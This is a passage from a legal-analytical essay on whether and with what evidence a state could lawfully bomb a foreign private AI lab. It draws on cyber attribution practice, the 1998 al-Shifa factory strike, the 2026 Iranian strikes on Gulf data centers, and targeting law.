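Governments often accuse each other of cyberattacks without publishing much evidence. CCDCOE's *Attribution*, a page from a NATO-linked cyber defense center in Estonia, lists eleven governments that deny any legal duty to publish it, including those of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The United States said in 2016 that a state "acts as its own judge of the facts" and may respond without first revealing its evidence. Russia objects to public accusations made without technical proof.

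This position is compatible with the Court's judgments, because a government can have conclusive evidence and keep it secret. The Dutch government also sees no duty to publish evidence, but accepts that a state relying on self-defense may have to produce it if the case reaches the Court. A case between the United States and China probably never would, so the audience for A's evidence would be its allies and the Security Council. Article 51 requires A to report what it has done, but does not expressly require it to attach proof.

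The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) proposes that the law require a state that publicly blames another for a cyberattack to give enough evidence for others to check the accusation. The Chinese members of the 2025 group also worry about unsupported accusations, which they warn could lead to unjustified acts of self-defense.

This concern applies even more to an AI lab. A cyberattack leaves damaged machines that outside experts can inspect, whereas a training run leaves nothing in A to examine. If A bombed L and kept its evidence secret, other governments would have only A's word that there had been anything to defend against.

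### Signs of a secret state project

Suppose B has secretly turned part of L into a weapons program, and L's engineers are building a model to disable A's power grid. A suspects this and wants to prove it.

An order from B's government would again be the best evidence, but only a few people would have seen it, probably on a classified network.

Staff records could show who really manages the project. If the team's leaders are serving officers who report to B's cyber command, L may be little more than a cover. Online career profiles might show that an engineer used to work for an intelligence agency, but such a background is common in this industry and doesn't establish whose orders the engineer follows now.

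A is unlikely to learn what work a classified contract covers. It is more likely to discover only that the home state paid the developer, perhaps from an unexplained line in a budget. That payment could be for a weapons program, but it could also be for a large purchase of translation software.

Guards and fences are the easiest evidence for A to see, because satellites can photograph them, but they are also the weakest. Governments protect private nuclear power stations and chemical works, and a government worried about theft has good reason to put soldiers around a lab it does not run.

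A satellite also cannot show what the computers inside are doing. Buzatu (2026) points out in *Bombing Clouds* that outsiders cannot easily tell which data or programs a cloud data center is handling at a given moment, because providers move work between sites and keep the details secret. The Intercept reports that Microsoft runs cloud regions in Iowa and Virginia exclusively for the Pentagon, but that Amazon does not reveal where its equivalents are. Even if A knew that a site was military, it could not tell from that alone whether the army was training a weapon there or storing payroll records.

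A would therefore depend on spies, hackers and people who leave the project. The Court prefers evidence from the time of the events, given by people with direct knowledge, and gives particular weight to admissions against a state's own interest. It is cautious about material prepared specially for a case. An engineer who fled B with the team's emails would be a valuable witness, but B would say that A had paid for the testimony and forged the emails.

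The emails might still be usable as evidence even if they were stolen. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court condemned Britain's minesweeping but still relied on what the sweep had found. Chen and colleagues disagreed about using such evidence. The Chinese scholars would not let a state base a public accusation on illegally obtained evidence, while the Europeans would let it use the evidence but hold it separately responsible for the theft. The Chinese scholars' views do not bind their government, but they would be awkward for it if it ever justified a strike with files hacked from an American lab.

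### The medicine factory in Khartoum

The closest precedent for a strike on an AI lab is the United States' bombing of the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in August 1998. The factory was privately owned, the United States was not at war with Sudan, and it based the strike on secret evidence.

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. On August 20 the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The missiles destroyed the factory and killed a night watchman.

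The American ambassador, Bill Richardson, informed the Security Council the same day. His report, the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (1998), invoked Article 51 and blamed bin Laden's organization for the bombings. It said that the group had facilities in Sudan, including one "at which chemical weapons have been produced", and that more attacks were in preparation. It did not name the factory or its owner. A day later, Clinton (1998), in *Text of a Letter from the President to the Speaker*, made the weaker claim that the target produced "materials for chemical weapons".

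The claim about chemical weapons relied heavily on one soil sample. Months earlier, someone working for the CIA had collected soil near the factory, and a laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Critics replied that the sample came from outside the factory's grounds, that one test by one laboratory was not enough, and that the test might have confused EMPTA with a pesticide. The factory's owner hired a Boston University chemist, who tested samples from the ruins and found no trace of EMPTA. The factory made medicines, and a UN committee had approved a sale of its veterinary drugs to Iraq.

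The link to bin Laden was also doubtful. The day after the strike, RFE/RL's *Afghanistan* (1998) reported as fact that he had organized and financed the facilities. But Salah Idris, a Sudanese-born Saudi businessman, had bought the factory about five months earlier, and American officials had not known this when they chose the target. The government then accused Idris of ties to terrorists and froze his money in American banks. He sued, and in May 1999 it released the money without having to prove anything in court.

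American officials kept defending their decision, but in 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment of the factory.

### How other governments and the courts reacted

Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators. The Council met behind closed doors on August 24 and took no action, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Monday, August 24, 1998* (1998). The Arab League condemned the strike on Sudan but did not mention Afghanistan. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, supported Sudan's request in the United Nations' *Letter dated 25 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative of Colombia* (1998). Britain supported the strikes, and Russia criticized them.

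A month later Arab governments circulated a draft resolution demanding a UN investigation of the chemical weapons claim, as the Mail & Guardian's *UN discusses US bombing of Sudanese factory* (1998) reported. The investigation never took place, but the United States could have vetoed the resolution, so the Security Council's inaction does not show that governments thought the strike was lawful.

The Arab League's silence about Afghanistan might suggest that governments objected less to bombing terrorist camps than to bombing a factory on thin evidence. The inference is weak, because Sudan was a member of the League and Afghanistan was not. IPS, a news agency, reported that Arab and Islamic organizations supported both countries grudgingly.

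Idris also tried to make the United States pay for the factory. His company asked the Court of Federal Claims for $50 million, arguing that the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. The court dismissed the claim, and an appeals court agreed in 2004 that this rule does not cover property the president destroyed because he considered it an enemy's. In another suit, the owners asked for a declaration that the refusal to compensate them broke international law, and said officials had defamed them. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed that suit in 2010 because the court would have had to judge the president's decision to attack, which it considered a political question. The courts did not decide in either case whether the factory had made chemical weapons.

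If A bombed L by mistake, L's shareholders could expect similar treatment in A's courts, at least if A's law resembled America's. B could still bring its own international claim, because the missiles hit its territory.

### Whom did the United States blame?

The United States blamed al-Qaeda for the armed attack. Richardson wrote that Sudan's government had cooperated with the group and ignored repeated requests to stop, and Clinton wrote that the group had "extensive ties to the government". Neither claimed that Sudan had ordered the embassy bombings or that the factory's work was legally attributable to Sudan, and neither mentioned Idris in his letter. The United States argued that it was acting in self-defense against a non-state actor, and that Sudan's lack of cooperation justified acting without its consent.

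Al-Shifa is therefore an example of a government bombing a private factory without attributing the factory's work to the host state. A would certainly cite it, but the United States, unlike A, was responding to embassy bombings that had already killed hundreds of people, and it claimed that the factory belonged to the attackers' network. Without the bombings, the United States would have had only a suspicion that a factory was making something dangerous, which is much closer to A's complaint about L.

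The United States was right about who had bombed its embassies, but that did not make its intelligence about the factory right. If A could prove that a team at L had blacked out its cities, it would still need separate evidence that the team was using the building A meant to bomb.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The next day Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A drone also damaged a third in Bahrain, though it may have been aimed at something nearby. The fires and power cuts disrupted banking and food delivery apps, and the centers in the Emirates were still not working normally on March 11. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of an armed force deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

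Iranian state television said the aim was to identify the centers' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". On March 11, the Tasnim news agency posted a list of dozens of sites in the region, including Microsoft and Google data centers, under the heading "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". The Intercept describes Tasnim as quasi-official, so the list was a serious threat but not a formal statement of Iran's legal position. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5.

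A would find little support in these strikes for the argument that states now treat technology companies as part of their home states. Iran was fighting a war when it made its claim, and the claim was about what the buildings were used for, so Iran did not need to show that Amazon's acts were legally attributable to the United States.

### What the law of targeting asks

Once a war is under way, the law of armed conflict decides what each side may attack. Under that law, a building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain that the particular data center must be serving the military, or be going to serve it, and that Amazon's contracts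 with the Pentagon do not settle whether it qualifies.

Nobody has published evidence that the Gulf centers were being used for military purposes. American rules generally require contractors to store military data in the United States or on military premises, which makes such use less likely. A side in doubt about a building's status must treat it as civilian and may not bomb it to find out. The Iranian broadcast seemed to suggest that Iran had done this. If the centers had no present or planned military use, the strikes were unlawful. Moffet and Travers go further and consider them likely war crimes.

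Even if the site had a military use, the attacker would still have had to take feasible precautions and avoid civilian harm that was excessive compared with the military advantage it expected. Lawyers disagree about how to count damage to civilian-only servers in the same building. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would count damage to the civilian part as civilian harm.

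Neither ownership nor attribution is part of this test. If A and B were already at war and B's army ran its targeting software in L's data center, A could treat the building as a military objective even though L was entirely private. If B's pension office kept its records on government servers, the office's work would count as an act of B, but the building housing the servers would still be civilian. Buzatu likewise distinguishes a private site's status as a target from a state's responsibility for conduct there.

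The Gulf strikes are therefore very weak evidence of when A may start a war. Klonowska and Schmitt leave that question out because the law of armed conflict binds both sides no matter who was right to fight. Iran's right to use force in the Emirates depended on whether the Emirates had attacked it, perhaps by lending bases for the American campaign, and finding military files on an Amazon server would not have settled that.

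A state that claims self-defense has to satisfy both bodies of law. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States had to show that Iran was responsible for an armed attack and that the platforms were a legitimate military target. The United States said that Iranian forces used the platforms to track ships and launch raids, but the ICJ was not convinced on either point. If A proved that B's army was using L's data center, A would have grounds to call the data center a legitimate military target, but it would still have to show that B was responsible for an armed attack.

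Even during a war, A might not be allowed to bomb the training run it feared. Klonowska and Schmitt say that having trained a military model in the past does not make a data center a lawful target. The Intercept asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar, about an Amazon data center in Indiana that helped build Claude. He thought it could become a lawful target if it was currently training the model for use in military operations. An unfinished general-purpose model may have no military user yet, so A would need good evidence that B's forces were going to use it. A guess that every army will eventually want the best model would be too speculative.
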